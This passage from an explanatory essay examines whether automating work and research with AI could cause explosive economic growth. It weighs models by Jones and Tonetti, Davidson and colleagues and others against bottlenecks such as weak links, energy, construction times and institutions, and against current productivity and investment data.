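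Saving and building more can't overcome this for long. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an American economy that starts with capital worth two and a half years of output. The economy invests a fifth of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If we use those numbers in the equation above and hold technology and the workforce fixed, growth stops once the capital stock has about doubled, because replacing worn-out machines then uses up all the investment. Output by then is only about a quarter higher. Output per person can keep rising only if technology keeps improving.

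### What changes when workers can be built

Now suppose AI and robots can do every job. A company that wants more workers can build them, so labour becomes another kind of capital, and the equation reduces to

output = B × K

where B is how much a unit of capital produces in a year. Doubling the machines now doubles output, and returns no longer diminish. The growth rate is the share of output invested, times B, minus the share of capital that wears out.

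With the numbers above, growth is 20% × 0.4 − 5%, or 3% a year. Full automation would let this growth continue indefinitely without new technology, but it would be no faster than today's. Rapid growth also requires machines to be cheap relative to what they produce. If the capital stock cost one year's output instead of two and a half, the economy would grow by 15% a year. If it cost six months' output, growth would be 35%.

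In an early model by Hanson (1998), computers first take the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and human wages rise because cheap computing makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later, computers take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Total output grows at least ten times as fast as before because machine workers can multiply as quickly as factories can make them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed many later models and also expect dramatic effects from automating production, even if people still do the research.

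If machines also do the research, B rises too, and growth can accelerate. More output then leads to more researchers, as it did in Kremer's theory before smaller families broke that loop. In a 2019 chapter, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this and found that bottlenecks could hold growth down, but that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

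### Feedback between software, chips and the wider economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed model of these loops. In this model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software makes AI workers cheaper, and some of those workers design better chips, which run still more AI workers. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

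Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in their plain-language summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output. Loops that are too weak separately can meet this condition together. For example, if a dollar brought back 60 cents through better software and another 50 cents through cheaper chips and higher output, the total would be $1.10.

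An economic explosion is possible even if r for software is below 1, because feedback loops in chip technology and chip production could also drive it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for chip production, the slowest of the three loops.

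To check their condition for explosive growth, Davidson and colleagues need data on the share of income that goes to workers, how steeply returns to research diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks AI has automated in each sector. Using past returns to research, they calculate that automating 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have been unusually high. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

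An economy above the threshold can still accelerate slowly. Suppose it grows by 3% a year at first and its growth rate rises with the 0.1 power of its size. Its growth is hyperbolic, but after thirty years the rate has risen only to 3.3%, and output doesn't become infinite for more than three centuries. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to diverge. Thirty years of data from such an economy would probably show nothing unusual.

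The 13% figure also depends on an assumption, which Davidson and colleagues state openly, that enough AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. Tasks that only people can do therefore never hold the economy back in the simple version of their model. In a model of this type, capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the machines' share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If those estimates are even roughly right, the assumption fits the past badly, and 13% is far too low a threshold for a real economy.

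Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. Automation can still overcome them if it is fast enough, but the result then depends on that speed and no longer on crossing a fixed threshold.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti build their whole model around these bottlenecks, which they call weak links. A restaurant with unlimited free food and only two waiters can still serve only as many people as two waiters can manage. In general, if AI makes some tasks unlimited and leaves the rest of the economy as it was,

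new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy that becomes unlimited, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily more of one can replace another. The table gives output as a multiple of today's.

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
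| Work that people do at a computer (a third) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which means that unlimited amounts of every kind of computer work would raise output by less than a fifth. Their best evidence for a low σ is that the share of business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has increased enormously. An extra unit of computing became worth less as computing became more plentiful.

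The table understates the gain because it holds output in the rest of the economy fixed. The people who used to do the computer work could move into nursing, building or repair, and machines with unlimited research ability would also find ways to make those jobs more productive.

Jones and Tonetti allow for this in a fuller model, in which automation produces ideas and ideas make more automation possible. They run two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

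If machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In the historical case, though, the paths with and without this limit don't visibly differ for more than 75 years.

The estimates behind the model are fragile. To measure how quickly machines took over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each period. Their central finding is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

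Critics mostly accept the reasoning about weak links but dispute how quickly AI will remove them. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take these constraints. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones present the model, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones expects.

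The model is of limited use for this question. In the historical case, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so half of those tasks are left after four decades. At the computer industry's rate of about 4%, half are left after 17 years. A superintelligence would, by definition, be better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks as soon as it existed, so neither rate is a good guide to what would follow, though both are better guides to an economy that never develops one.

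Superintelligence doesn't automatically remove the physical weak links in the economy. Someone still has to rewire old buildings and look after confused patients at night. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth speeds up only once machines have replaced the vast majority of weak links. The growth forecast therefore depends heavily on robots, and AI laboratories provide little evidence about them.

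### What would it take to double the economy in two weeks?

In the fastest forecasts, the economy doubles about every two weeks, the figure usually quoted from Hanson's growth modes. At that rate, it would double 26 times in a year and become 67 million times larger.

To double output with the same technology, an economy has to double its capital. Today's capital is worth two and a half years of output. An economy that doubles in two weeks produces only as much in that time as it would have produced in about twenty days at its starting rate. So even if people consumed nothing and invested everything, the whole stock of factories, mines, houses and power stations could cost no more than about twenty days' output, one forty-fifth of what it costs now. If people kept consuming four-fifths of what they produce, the limit would be four days' output.

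Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and projects that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. He expects the wider programme to cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a bigger share than canals, railways or motorways took when they were built. If capacity then began to double every two weeks, developers would have to build another 183 gigawatts in the first two weeks. At today's prices that would cost $7.5 trillion, nearly six times what the American economy produces in that time.

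Some construction steps also take longer than two weeks whatever the budget. Engineers usually rate ordinary concrete by its strength after 28 days, by which time the economy would have quadrupled. Davidson and colleagues cite figures showing that the world's stock of computing power for AI, perhaps the fastest-growing large investment anywhere, has doubled about every seven months since 2022. That is fifteen times slower than doubling every two weeks, and the AI industry has achieved it by drawing labour, materials and electricity from an economy hundreds of times its size, which the economy as a whole can't do.

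If output doubled every two weeks, energy would run short within months. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output, it would exceed all of that sunlight after 13 doublings, or six months. Making everything a thousand times more energy-efficient would add another twenty weeks. Without industry in space, this growth could therefore last only months, so a forecast that it would continue for a whole year assumes much more than superintelligent machines.

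### Robots that build robots

The usual proposal for rapid physical growth begins with AI directing existing workers and factories, as an expert engineer might guide an inexperienced team over a headset. Those factories make general-purpose robots, which then work in mines, on building sites and in chip plants, and make more robots and everything robots need. After that, the economy can double in the time its machines take to make a complete copy of themselves.

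To double, the system has to copy all of its parts. If robots could reproduce nearly everything in a month, but the machines that print circuits onto chips took a year to make, the whole system would double about once a year until someone found a faster way to make chips. This is the same weak-link problem as before, except that the bottleneck is machinery instead of human labour.

Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in two or three days using sunlight, water and minerals, so physics allows very fast copying. But duckweed only has to produce more of itself, while an economy has to produce turbines, medicines and several thousand other things that depend on one another. Duckweed is good evidence that a two-week doubling time for the economy is not impossible, but it is no evidence that engineers could achieve this soon.

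A slower version is much easier to believe because it doesn't require anything as strange as a power station that pays for itself in days. Robots could work around the clock, so the same factory could produce more each year. Suppose longer hours and better designs meant that capital cost only as much as it produces in a year. If the economy then reinvested three-quarters of its output, it would double about once a year. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast.

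### Law, taste and institutions

Even if robots could do all the work, people might not let them. Governments could ban driverless lorries, require a human doctor's signature or refuse permission for new power lines. Supporters of the explosive-growth forecast usually reply that such restrictions would cost a country an enormous amount of income. A country growing by 30% a year is almost 14 times as rich after a decade, whereas one growing by 2% is only 22% richer. They argue that few governments could keep their restrictions while a rival grew that fast. This argument is strongest for military and industrial technology, where falling behind is dangerous, and weaker where voters care more about safety or jobs than about income.

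People may also prefer some things to come from other people, such as teaching, live music or care in old age. This matters because growth statistics weight each product by how much people spend on it. If machine-made goods made up half of all spending and their output grew by 60% a year, they would add 30 percentage points to growth. If they became so cheap that they made up only 5% of spending, the same output growth would add only three points. For growth to stay explosive, people must keep finding new machine-made things they want to spend a large part of their income on. People have always found new things to spend on so far, but never nearly as fast as explosive growth would require.

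Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. They give the example of clinical trials, which would delay any drugs AI discovered. They criticise people who end their analysis at such delays, because trials depend partly on rules that people can change. Regulators could allow more testing by computer simulation or redesign the approval process.

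Institutions are a different sort of bottleneck from concrete or sunlight because they can change quickly when enough people want them to, but they can also resist a working technology for decades. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers. Their argument is a good reason to expect a long delay between superintelligence and its full economic effect, but we can't use it to estimate how long, because no institution has yet had to respond to superintelligence.

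### Signs of an approaching acceleration

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for an approaching economic singularity in ordinary statistics. For example, if machines were becoming good substitutes for people, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and computers should make up more and more of the value of capital. He concluded from the data then available that a singularity was not near.

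Jones and Tonetti's more recent figures are mixed. Capital's share of income in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as the tests require, but the share going to computers fell. These signs could also come late or not at all, since in the main version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share of income hardly changes.

The most direct evidence would be faster growth in productivity, or how much workers and machines produce from given inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff study largely completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity still appeared small. American productivity has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

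Spending on AI, by contrast, is very large. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that the build-out has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to output abroad. Higher interest rates also discouraged other investment, such as housing. Including the effect of the stock market boom, which made people richer and more willing to spend, brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%.

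These figures don't count against explosive growth, because they measure the effects of companies' spending on chips and buildings. Furman leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, and describes the signs of one so far as "debatable and not large". A data centre that opened last month has had no time to change the way the rest of the economy works.

The size of the spending is also weak evidence for rapid growth, because it shows only what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter try to work out those expectations in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They reason that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, and calculate that the spending planned up to 2027 is consistent with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. But investors can be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic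 cable in the late 1990s. They can also be right about profits without any explosion in output, since an AI company can earn a great deal by taking customers from other software firms or by doing existing office work for less. A company would buy as many chips as it could get whether it expected superintelligence or only expected to sell a better office assistant.
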